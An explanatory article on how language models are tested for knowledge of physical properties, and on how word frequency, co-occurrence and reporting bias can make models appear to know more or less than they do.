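# Word frequency in training text and the appearance of physical knowledge in language models

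## How language models are tested on physical properties

A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a very large body of text; chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. People write a great deal about everyday objects, so a model can often answer questions about their size, weight, colour or hardness, and researchers have built sets of test questions to find out how well. A typical item asks, in effect, "Which is heavier, a toaster or a wooden spoon?" The pair comes from VEC, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) that Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*

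A model that correctly answers "a toaster" when asked which of two objects is heavier may have learned something about what household objects weigh. Or it may favour the object named first in the question, the word that is more common in its training text, or the word that appears more often near "heavy". Marking the answer right or wrong does not distinguish between these causes, and much of the research on the subject tries to build tests that do.

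### Predicting the next word

A language model learns to predict words from a body of text called its pretraining corpus. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model would give the actual next word a somewhat higher probability. Some older models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn by filling in blanks in the middle of a sentence, but the principle is the same.

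Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Information about a toaster's weight is useful in training only when it improves those predictions. This may happen fairly often, because a story about dropping a toaster on one's foot continues differently from a story about dropping a spoon. Training can therefore teach a model some facts about weight, but it is just as likely to teach habits of wording that have little to do with weight. Writers also tend to leave out what is obvious, so some plain facts are scarce in the training text. This is known as reporting bias.

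Researchers use zero-shot testing to find out what a model learned from pretraining alone. The model gets the question with no worked examples and no training on the task. Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) argue for this method in *oLMpics*, an early collection of reasoning tests. If a model does well after training on a few thousand comparisons, researchers cannot easily tell whether it already had the ability or gained it from that training. One of their controls cuts a question about two people's ages down to "24", a blank and "55", with the nonsense words "blah" and "ya" as the possible answers. A model that learns this stripped task as quickly as the full one is making little use of the English it learned in pretraining.

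Failures in zero-shot tests are hard to interpret, because the model may lack the fact or may have been thrown off by an odd phrasing. Talmor and colleagues tried several phrasings for each task and kept the one on which the models did best on average, but still warned that a failure does not show that the model lacks the skill. The alternative is to put solved examples in the prompt. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses seven new tasks on everyday physics, in which the model must complete a scenario with a label such as "floats" or "sinks". Each prompt first presents two solved scenarios, because accuracy without them was too low.

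### Three formats

The simplest format names one object and offers possible values of a property. One VEC item gives "lemon" with the choices "round" and "triangle", and another gives "guitar" with the choices "wood" and "glass".

VEC tests knowledge of size, height, mass, temperature and hardness by having a model compare two objects. The mass pairs come from a dataset of household objects with known weights. Li and colleagues kept only pairs that differ by more than a pound, so that a person would notice the difference. In *PROST*, Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues (2021) made the comparison part of a short scenario. Several objects, ranging from a leaf to a microwave, each hit a hockey puck at the same speed, and the model has to pick the object whose puck slides farthest. This requires knowing some mechanics as well as the objects' weights, so the cause of a wrong answer is harder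 to identify.

Finally, a test can ask the model to judge whether a whole statement is true or false. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) generated such statements for *NEWTON* from templates such as "object 1 is more brittle than object 2", along with versions using "less" and "not". They took the correct answers from human annotators and kept only the object-property pairs on which at least three in four annotators agreed.

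Question format can greatly affect a model's score. NEWTON tests the same eight properties with true/false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-4 scored 69.6% on the true/false questions and 78.7% on the multiple-choice ones. Alpaca-LoRA-7B, a small open model, ranked second to GPT-4 on true/false with 65.2%, but scored only 26.4% on multiple choice. Either score alone would give a reader the wrong idea of what Alpaca-LoRA-7B had learned about brittleness.

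### Reading the answer off the model

Researchers can get an answer from a language model without having it write one, by comparing the probabilities it gives to candidate words. Talmor and colleagues gave their models a sentence stating that an airplane is usually much "blank" than a house in size, and checked whether "larger" or "smaller" had the higher probability in the blank, ignoring every other word. The largest RoBERTa model got 84% of such comparisons right. The other four pretrained models scored between 50% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

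Another way is to compare whole sentences, such as "A coin is smaller than a table" and "A coin is larger than a table". The probability of a sentence s with n words is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(s) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by another factor below one, so long sentences are less probable than short ones. Li and colleagues therefore used perplexity, P(s)^(−1/n), which corrects for length. The sentence with the lower perplexity counts as the model's answer.

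The probability a model gives a sentence depends on much besides whether the sentence is true. OPT-175B, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, scored 85% on materials by this method and 50.2% on mass. The mass score varied by only about 0.2 points from one wording to another, whereas random guessing on VEC's 654 mass items would vary by about two points. This suggests that the model nearly always gave the higher probability to the same word, "heavier" or "lighter", whatever the objects were, which would produce a score of 50% on an evenly split set of questions. If so, the test measured a preference between two adjectives and could not show whether the model had any knowledge of weights.

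Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) designed *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* to prevent this. Their items score the same target sentence after two different contexts. A piano stands in front of Ali, and Ali turns either left or right. The target T₁, that the piano is to Ali's right, fits the left turn (C₁) and clashes with the right turn (C₂), while the opposite target T₂ does the reverse. For full marks the model must satisfy both

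P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₁) < P(T₂ | C₂).

Each inequality has the same sentence on both sides, so the sentence's overall frequency cannot decide the result. Scored this way, the best of twenty open models reached 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) reported a related finding about grammar in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, using 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probabilities were informative within closely matched pairs, but they separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not matched.

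The remaining method is to ask the model directly and read its answer. This is the closest to testing a person, but it also tests whether the model can follow instructions. When Ivanova and colleagues asked the models they tested to rate each scenario from 1 to 5, or to choose the better of two contexts, many gave the same reply to every item. Using sentence probabilities instead gave better results in nearly all cases.

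That ranking no longer holds everywhere. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, compared the methods on seventeen open models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The task was to pick the sentence with the emphasis in the right place, for instance on "senator" in reply to a question about who received a book. Sentence probabilities gave better results in the small models, but in the larger Gemma 4 models, a direct choice between two sentences gave much better results. Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom write emphasis unprompted, which lowers the probability of right and wrong versions alike. Although the test concerned language, the same problem plausibly affects tests of physical properties, since hardly anyone writes that a toaster is heavier than a wooden spoon. Sentence probabilities may therefore understate what a capable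 model can do.

### What counts as knowing a property

In testing, a model counts as knowing a property if it answers correctly when the wording or order changes and when the pair of objects is unfamiliar, and does so for a reason connected with the property. This definition leaves aside whether such knowledge requires contact with the objects themselves, which is one of the questions discussed under the name of grounding. Models have often failed to meet even this modest standard.

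Changing only the order of the options has led many models to answer incorrectly. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues put the options of each PROST question in every possible order. T5, a Google model of that period, was right 52.4% of the time when the correct object came first in the scene and 1.9% of the time when it came third. Accuracy also changed when a question was reversed, for example by asking for the shortest distance instead of the longest. For the largest GPT-2, the average gap between the two versions was 30.6 percentage points. Among models with only pretraining that were tested on every question, the best scored 31.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

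The order in which items are presented can affect newer models' answers too. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare rivers by length, mountains by height, cities by population and so on. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, was almost twice as likely to answer correctly when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. The usual remedy is to ask every question several times. Lehmann and colleagues used six wordings, three asking for the higher value and three for the lower, each in both orders, for twelve prompts per pair.

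A model that scores well on familiar material can fail on unfamiliar material. Talmor and colleagues found that the largest RoBERTa compared people's ages with 98% accuracy. When they gave it a sentence about years of birth but filled in numbers that look like ages, accuracy fell to 12%. The model answered as if the sentence were still about ages, so its higher score had depended more on the numbers than on the question.

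The requirement that the reason be connected with the property is the hardest to check, since nobody can observe a reason directly. Lehmann and colleagues also asked each model for the figures, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, to see whether its choice agreed with its own numbers. Often it did not, and choosing according to the numbers would have produced more correct answers than the models gave. A model can evidently hold a fact and still answer the question on some other basis.

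### Confounds and count-only baselines

A language model can give the right answer about a physical property without any knowledge of it. Mount Everest is famous because it is the tallest mountain, so a model that always names the more famous of two mountains will correctly answer "Everest" when asked which is taller. Fame is a confound here, meaning a third factor that is correlated with both the correct answer and the model's answer, and so can make the model appear to have knowledge it lacks. The most important confound in tests of physical knowledge is word frequency, which is how often a word or name occurs in a corpus, regardless of the surrounding text.

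A count-only baseline answers the test questions from corpus word counts alone, which shows how well a model could score by relying on word frequency. The simplest version picks whichever name occurs more often. If the heavier object has the more common name in 70 of 100 pairs, this rule scores 70% without any information about weight. A model's score of 72% on the same pairs is therefore very little evidence that it knows about weight. A score of 95% is stronger evidence, because at least 25 of the correct answers must be on the 30 pairs that the rule gets wrong. Matching the rule's score does not prove that a model relies on frequency, since the model may get different pairs right. A careful comparison therefore checks the answers pair by pair.

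Lehmann and colleagues built a similar baseline, using page views instead of word counts. Their simple statistical model used only which item was more popular and which was more strongly associated with words like "longest", and it could also learn a preference for one position. It predicted the smallest language models' choices better than the numbers those models gave. For larger models, the numbers predicted choices better, though the surface cues remained competitive. Careful test design does not entirely remove the influence of frequency either. In EWoK, which uses paired contexts, word frequency still had a significant positive effect on the models' scores after Ivanova and colleagues controlled for subject matter and other features of the items.

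### Which models the evidence comes from

Much of the detailed evidence comes from small or older models, often because researchers can count words only in a searchable corpus, and the developers of the leading models do not publish their training data. Wang and colleagues had to leave GPT-4's size and training data blank when they listed the models they tested for NEWTON. Even recent overviews rely on old results. For example, the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites papers from 2022 and 2023 for failures on size, weight and softness.

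The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than these. Results from GPT-4.1, itself no longer among the strongest, give some idea of the difference. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026), a study of robot-control models, used GPT-4.1 to label the properties of everyday objects. The study asked the model which of two named objects had more of a property, presenting each pair in both orders. Checked against human judgements or measurements, the answers were about 97% accurate on size, 84% on mass and 81% on fragility. The object pairs differ from VEC's, so the figures are not directly comparable, but 84% on mass is far above OPT-175B's roughly chance-level accuracy. The study did not control for word frequency, so it is unclear how accurate a baseline using only word counts would have been.

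The leading models also learn from images. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes models built from the outset to handle text, images, audio and video, and Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists all four as training data for a model that generates video. Word counts from text cover only part of such a model's training data, so a finding about a text-only model from 2019 or 2022 needs to be retested before anyone applies it to the leading models.

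## Word frequency, co-occurrence and reporting bias

A count-only baseline can use several counts, which discussions of language models often don't distinguish. If the question is what colour bananas are, word frequency can mean how often the object's name, "banana", appears or how often the correct answer, "yellow", appears. Co-occurrence is how often the two words appear near each other, where "near" can mean side by side or within a hundred words.

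These counts lead to different mistakes. A model that favours common names will be wrong when the less common of two objects is heavier, while one that favours common answer words will label almost everything black or white. Co-occurrence is harder to separate from knowledge because it connects the object with the property. For example, "yellow" may well appear near "banana" because bananas are yellow.

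### Shares and pointwise mutual information

A raw co-occurrence count depends heavily on how common the words are. "White car" probably outnumbers "white kayak" in any large corpus, simply because people write more about cars. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, removed this effect by dividing each count by the object's total. They counted how often a colour word c comes before the name of an object o, and calculated

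P(c | o) = count(c, o) / Σ count(c′, o),

where the sum runs over all eleven colours in their study. Each object's shares add up to one, so it no longer matters how much people write about that object. It still matters how common the colour word is. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found "black" in 3.2% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. A word that common has a head start over "purple" with almost any object.

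Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for the frequency of both words. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Here P(x) is the count of x divided by the size of the corpus, and P(x, y) is the count of x and y together divided by the same number. A PMI of zero means that the two words occur together as often as expected by chance. For any one object, ranking colours by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by their share divided by the colour word's overall frequency. Suppose "white" comes before "orchid" 300 times and "purple" 100 times, but "white" is ten times as common as "purple" in the corpus. Purple then has the higher PMI, even though white's share is three times as large.

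PMI overrates rare words. For example, a corpus of a million words might contain "banana" 1,000 times and "yellow" 500 times, with 50 of the occurrences of "yellow" next to "banana". That is 100 times more than chance predicts. If the misspelling "yelow" occurs once, next to "banana", that is 1,000 times more than chance predicts, so the misspelling has a higher PMI with "banana" than the correct spelling does. Researchers often set a minimum count to exclude such cases.

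### Green bananas

Paik and colleagues found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books Ngram Corpus, a set of word counts from digitised books. "Green banana" therefore accounts for 81% of the two phrases' combined occurrences (4.32 / 5.32), so picking the more frequent colour would give green as the colour of bananas.

Switching to PMI may not help. The difference between the two colours is

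PMI(green, banana) − PMI(yellow, banana) = log [4.32 × P(yellow) / P(green)],

so "yellow" wins only if "green" is more than 4.32 times as common as "yellow" in the corpus as a whole. Even then the rule would have reached the right answer because of how often people use the two colour words in general, which has nothing to do with bananas.

At least one language model makes an error that matches the counts. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the large version of RoBERTa the sentence "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color", followed by a blank, and the model ranked "green" first. One would expect this error if the model relied on this count, but a single error does not show that it does.

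### Reporting bias

Green bananas are common in print because "green" tells the reader that the fruit is not ripe, whereas "yellow" adds little to "banana". Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used the term "reporting bias" for the general mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it occurs. Their paper, *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, is about computer systems that collect facts from text. Such systems often assumed that the more often people write a claim, the more likely it is to be true.

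Gordon and Van Durme used counts from about a trillion words of web text to test whether text mentions events more often when they happen more often. "Murdered" occurred almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

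They gave two reasons for the gap. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxim of quantity holds that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People leave out what the listener already knows or can work out, so they are more likely to mention a pencil's color when it is blue than when it is yellow. The second is that people write about what interests them, and murder interests them more than breathing does.

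Reporting bias can distort frequencies without reversing their order. Brown hair is far more common than red hair, and "brown hair" is also the more frequent phrase, by 594,997 to 382,989, but red hair is still mentioned far more often than its share of the population would predict. The size of the distortion also depends on the type of writing, since an encyclopedia and a novel leave out different things. No single correction will therefore turn text counts into real-world frequencies. PMI cannot do it either, because it only compares text counts with each other.

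Reporting bias is an especially serious problem for physical knowledge. Gordon and Van Durme list facts that people hardly ever state, such as that solid objects tend to keep their shape and colour. But they also point out that text conveys many facts indirectly. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A model that learns to predict such sentences could learn something about fragility that a count of how often "fragile" occurs next to "glass" would not capture. Simple co-occurrence counts therefore understate what a model can learn from a corpus.

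### Amplification in language models

Language models might overcome reporting bias by combining such indirect evidence. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this by repeating the earlier experiments with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used published statistics to estimate how often various events occur in a person's life, from blinking to being murdered. They then compared these estimates with web counts and with the models' scores for verbs after openings such as "The person is".

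The models did worse than the counts overall. Shwartz and Choi measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The divergence was 2.94 for the web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were more accurate than the counts on some everyday actions, including eating and blinking, but they overestimated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the counts did. BERT's overestimate of dying may come from its training on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

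This evidence of amplification is not very strong. RoBERTa's figure is close to the one from the counts, and completing an opening like "The person is" doesn't require estimating how often anything happens. A model could encode the fact that people breathe constantly and still correctly predict that writers seldom mention it. The models are also small by current standards.

A second experiment shows that reporting bias can get into a test's answer key. Shwartz and Choi collected Wikipedia sentences in which a colour describes a noun, hid the colour and had the models guess it, counting whatever colour the Wikipedia author had written as correct. Further training on more than a million such sentences raised the larger BERT model's accuracy from 56.4% to 70.1%, but afterwards both large models' first choice for the blank in "The ___ banana is tasty" was green. Paik and colleagues avoided the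 problem by building their CoDa dataset from people's answers about what colours objects usually are.

### Counting words in a large corpus

The oldest method is a table of n-grams, which are sequences of n words. "Green banana" is a 2-gram, or bigram. The table lists each sequence in the corpus with its count, and it grows quickly as n increases. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports that a table of 5-grams for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. Published tables therefore usually stop at five words and leave out rare sequences, so a phrase can occur in the corpus but be missing from the table.

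Their search engine, infini-gram, avoids the table by using a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there. For example, if the whole text is "banana", its endings in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". To count "ana", a program finds the first and last endings that begin with those letters, which here are "ana" and "anana", so the count is two. Because the list is sorted, the program can find them without reading the whole text. Infini-gram takes less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens.

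Corpora that anyone can search this way include the Pile, which EleutherAI used to train its Pythia models, and the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can therefore count words in the actual text these models learned from.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one of two newer tools that extend the method. Its index is 44% of the size of the text, whereas infini-gram's is several times larger than the text. This makes it practical to index much bigger collections, and infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page lists seven monthly web crawls from 2025.

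*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search engine that finds phrases with similar words, or with words added or left out, as well as exact matches. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. This helps with synonyms but carries a risk for tests of physical properties. The engine gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity score of about 0.62, where an exact match scores 1. A loose search for "yellow banana" could plausibly also return "green banana", mixing the phrases that the researcher wants to compare.

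### Stand-ins for a closed corpus

When a model's training data is unpublished, researchers need a substitute for the real counts, such as a general list of word frequencies or a measure of popularity like Wikipedia page views. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of how models handle grammar in sentences with rare words, takes its frequencies from a list called wordfreq.

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) studied how often models invent authors for scientific papers, using citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training text. They checked this stand-in by searching for 6,048 papers in two open corpora. Papers with more citations appeared more often on average, which supports using citation counts to compare large groups of papers. It is weaker evidence that citations are a good guide to any single paper.

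Popularity measures cover only the object's name. *LMEnt* (2025), a toolkit for tracing what models know back to their training text, compares several possible predictors of models' accuracy on factual questions. The number of passages containing both the subject of the question and its answer predicted accuracy better than the subject's page views did.

Word embeddings can stand in for co-occurrence. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Lehmann and colleagues used embeddings to estimate how strongly a river's name goes with "long" rather than "short". For an entity with embedding e, the score is

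cos(e, v⁺ − v⁻),

where v⁺ and v⁻ represent the two ends of the scale, and the cosine is higher when e points towards the "long" end. Their embeddings, called Numberbatch, also draw on a database of common-sense facts. The scores may therefore contain some real knowledge about the objects as well as word statistics.

### Errors in the counts

Counting errors tend to make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. A baseline with inaccurate counts usually scores lower than one with accurate counts, so the model beats it more easily. Controlling for a poor measure of frequency removes only part of frequency's effect, and the rest can be mistaken for knowledge.

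Many errors come from words with more than one meaning. A program that looks for colour words before nouns will take "orange tree" to mean that the tree is orange. Names cause similar errors. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how computers build databases of facts, gives the example of "Elvis", which usually means Elvis Presley but sometimes Elvis Costello. Kamath and colleagues checked samples by hand to measure the effect. Number words and other signs of counting appeared in 8.8% of LAION captions, but only about 1.7% of captions gave the number of objects in the picture.

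Searches can also undercount because the wording differs. A search for "sofa" does not count "couch", and a search for "grey" does not count "gray". *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) treats the exact count of a sentence as a minimum because a reprint with different punctuation will not match. The tools also differ in what they match. Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, so a search for "banana" misses "Banana", and it searches by character, so a search for "iron" also matches the middle of "environment".

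Co-occurrence counts also depend on the window, the greatest distance allowed between the two words. A bigram count includes "yellow banana" but not "the banana was yellow". By default, infini-gram allows up to 100 tokens between two search terms, so it can count "banana" with "green" when the text describes a banana beside a green bowl. For very common terms, it checks only a sample of documents, and it can report zero for a pair of ordinary words such as "birds" and "oil". Even a wide window may miss relevant information. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues note that a longer passage may describe an object's typical colour, and that a model may have learned the difference between "most bananas" and "this banana".

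Finally, the corpus used for counting may differ from the one the model learned from. Nik Khah compared how often 747 sentences from six novels occur in the Pile and in OLMo 2's corpus. The rank correlation was only 0.15, where 1 would mean an identical order. One sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about a hundred times in the OLMo corpus and about ten times in the Pile. Counts of a common word like "banana" probably agree much better, but counts of rarer phrases such as "yellow kayak" may not, and a baseline for colour depends on many such phrases.

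## How frequency produces correct answers without knowledge

A language model can correctly pick the larger of two cities by choosing the name that appears more often in its training text, because people write more about large cities than about small ones. It can also get an object's colour right by favouring a common colour word, if that word happens to be correct. Neither method requires any knowledge of the cities or the object.

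### Picking the more familiar name

People take the same shortcut. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has the larger population. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans did, although about half had never heard of San Antonio. Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain this by what they call the recognition heuristic, in which a person who recognises only one of two things infers that it has the higher value.

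The rule works for cities because newspapers tend to mention larger cities more often, and people tend to recognise the names that newspapers mention often. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The number of articles correlated 0.70 with a city's population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised its name. Recognition correlated only 0.60 with population. Recognition of large cities that get little coverage, such as Essen and Dortmund, was about as low as their coverage would suggest.

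A person who relies on this rule can do better than someone who knows more. Suppose a student recognises 50 of the 100 largest German cities. When she recognises only one city in a pair, that city is the larger one 80% of the time. When she recognises both, she picks the larger one 60% of the time, and when she recognises neither, she guesses. If a test covers every possible pair, about 50.5% of the pairs contain one city she recognises, and the remaining pairs divide equally between both and neither. Her expected score is

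0.505 × 0.8 + 0.2475 × 0.6 + 0.2475 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68.

Her sister recognises all 100 cities and also picks the larger of two recognised cities 60% of the time. She can never use the rule, so she scores 60%.

Repetition alone can have the same effect. In another experiment, residents of Munich saw the names of American cities in weekly sessions. In the fourth week, they had to choose the larger of two cities, one they had first come across in the experiment and one that was new to them. They chose the familiar city 74.3% of the time, though they had learned nothing about its population in the sessions.

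Pretraining may affect a language model similarly, but nearly every name in a typical test appears in the pretraining corpus, so the model can seldom rely on recognising only one of them. A closer parallel is the fluency heuristic, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) describe in *The recognition heuristic*, a review of later research. Under this heuristic, a person who recognises both names chooses the one they recognise more quickly. Similarly, a language model would prefer the name that occurs more often in its pretraining corpus.

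Such a preference can take two forms. A model may pick the more common name whatever the question is, so that it correctly answers which river is longer but not which is shorter. Asking both questions exposes this, because the model then averages 50% on the pair. Alternatively, the model may have linked being well known with being large, in which case it will answer both questions consistently and reversing the question will not reveal the shortcut. Lehmann and colleagues asked questions in both directions and still found a small popularity effect, which suggests that models do link fame with size.

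According to the review by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the recognition heuristic works only if recognition is a good guide to the property in question and the pairs are a fair sample of the things being compared. A quiz writer who chooses pairs for their surprising answers breaks the second condition. Even the first is doubtful for household objects, because people write about spoons more often than anvils for reasons that have little to do with weight. Researchers therefore have to check separately for each test whether the more common name is usually the right answer.

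### Favouring a common answer word

The probability a model gives an answer depends partly on the question and partly on how common the answer is in general. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) measured the second part by replacing the question with a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:", and counting the option with the highest probability as the model's choice.

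A model can get a respectable score by favouring one word, whatever the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters was right 62.2% of the time when given neither the passage nor the question, and 61.1% of the time when given both. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 37.8% when given neither. The two scores without the passage or question add up to 100%, so one model evidently answered "yes" every time and the other "no". The smaller model scored higher only because the word it gave was the correct answer more often.

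A model that favours "black" and "white" would likewise score higher on a colour test with many black and white objects. A fixed preference does not improve the score on an evenly balanced test, as probably happened with OPT-175B on mass.

### Competing wordings and the prior

A preference for common wording can also make a model appear to have less knowledge than it has. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a language model also gives probability to answers that are not on the list, such as "bathtub". These take probability away from "whirlpool bath", which is already a rare phrase, so a wrong option may get a higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where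 a surface form is one wording of an idea. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

Their correction divides each answer's probability by its prior, which is the probability the model gives it after the neutral prompt:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

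This is pointwise mutual information without the logarithm, using a model's probabilities instead of corpus counts. Suppose a model gives "black" a probability of 0.06 and "purple" 0.04 when asked the colour of an aubergine, but gives them 0.05 and 0.01 after the neutral prompt. Dividing the first pair by the second gives corrected scores of 1.2 for "black" and 4 for "purple". The model has learned something about aubergines, but its answer would be "black" if it were chosen by raw probability.

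For the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, which contains the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options each. Without the question, the model chose the right OpenBookQA option only 10.6% of the time, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Dividing out the prior helped so much there because the option with the highest prior probability was usually wrong.

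On ARC Easy, another set of school science questions, the same correction lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers, and think the set favours answers that are likely even without the question. The correction removes that advantage by dividing out this prior probability.

Competing wordings may not fully explain the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One item asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed such items so that the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each cause, which left no other wording to compete. (EWoK's scoring uses the same idea.) Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" greatly lowered the probability of the original sentence but made almost no difference in the reversed version. Over the whole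 set, however, plain probabilities did better on the reversed items for only four of the eight models, and the largest GPT-3 did slightly worse, at 83.6% against 85.2%. Reversing can make the wording less natural, which may account for some of this. Still, the result suggests that the correction does more than remove competition between synonyms.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) works out when competition between wordings could change an answer. It cannot if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for every other wording. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined total with "puddle" would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still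 have the higher probability.

Listing the options in the prompt usually brings a model into this safe range. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. For models that benefit from seeing the options, dividing out the prior generally made accuracy worse. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the correction penalises an answer for being right often. If "metal" is the correct material for many objects, a model may reasonably give it a high prior, but the correction lowers its score every time. However, listing the options lowered accuracy for some models trained only to predict text.

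### Separating knowledge from frequency

A simple calculation illustrates how a score can reflect both knowledge and a preference for common names, though it does not describe how any real model works.

Suppose a test asks which of two objects is heavier. In an agreeing pair, the heavier object has the more frequent name, and in a conflicting pair it has the less frequent one. The model knows the answer to a share k of the pairs. On the rest, it picks the more frequent name with probability f. Its accuracy is then

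A = k + (1 − k)f on agreeing pairs, and
C = k + (1 − k)(1 − f) on conflicting pairs.

Adding the two equations gives A + C = 1 + k, so k = A + C − 1. If the model scores 85% on agreeing pairs and 55% on conflicting pairs, k is 0.40, meaning that 40% of its answers come from knowledge. The first equation then gives f = (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.75, so the model picks the more frequent name in 75% of the remaining cases.

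The overall score depends on the mix of pairs. If 70% of the pairs agree, the score is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.76. A reader who saw only the 76% and corrected for guessing in the usual way would conclude that the model knew 52% of the answers. If equal numbers of pairs agree and conflict, f cancels out and the overall score is (1 + k)/2, or 70%.

The table compares three imaginary models on a test in which 70% of the pairs agree.

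| Imaginary model | k | f | Agreeing pairs | Conflicting pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the frequent name | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Knows 40%, otherwise guesses | 0.40 | 0.50 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Knows 40%, otherwise leans towards the frequent name | 0.40 | 0.75 | 85% | 55% | 76% |

The first two models have the same overall score, even though one of them has no knowledge. The scores of the last two differ by six points despite their equal knowledge.

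The calculation assumes that k is the same for agreeing and conflicting pairs, which may be false, for instance if a model has more knowledge of the objects in one group. If the shares are k₁ for agreeing pairs and k₂ for conflicting pairs, then A + C − 1 equals (1 − f)k₁ + f k₂. The estimate is then a weighted average of the two shares, with more weight on k₂ when f is above one half.

The measure k also counts every cue other than name frequency as knowledge. A model that knows nothing about weight could always pick the object whose name appears more often near "heavy". If this works for 70% of the agreeing pairs and 70% of the conflicting ones, k is 0.40, the same as for the second model in the table. A low k is therefore good evidence that a model makes little use of knowledge on the test, but a high k only rules out name frequency as the explanation.

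### How much simple statistics explain

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, also measured how closely models' word probabilities follow simple statistics in general. They examined 1,418 snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters, taken at different stages of training. They recorded the probability each snapshot gave to words in ordinary web sentences that were not in the training data. They then tried to predict the logarithm of that probability from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability (roughly, how often it follows the four words before it), and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

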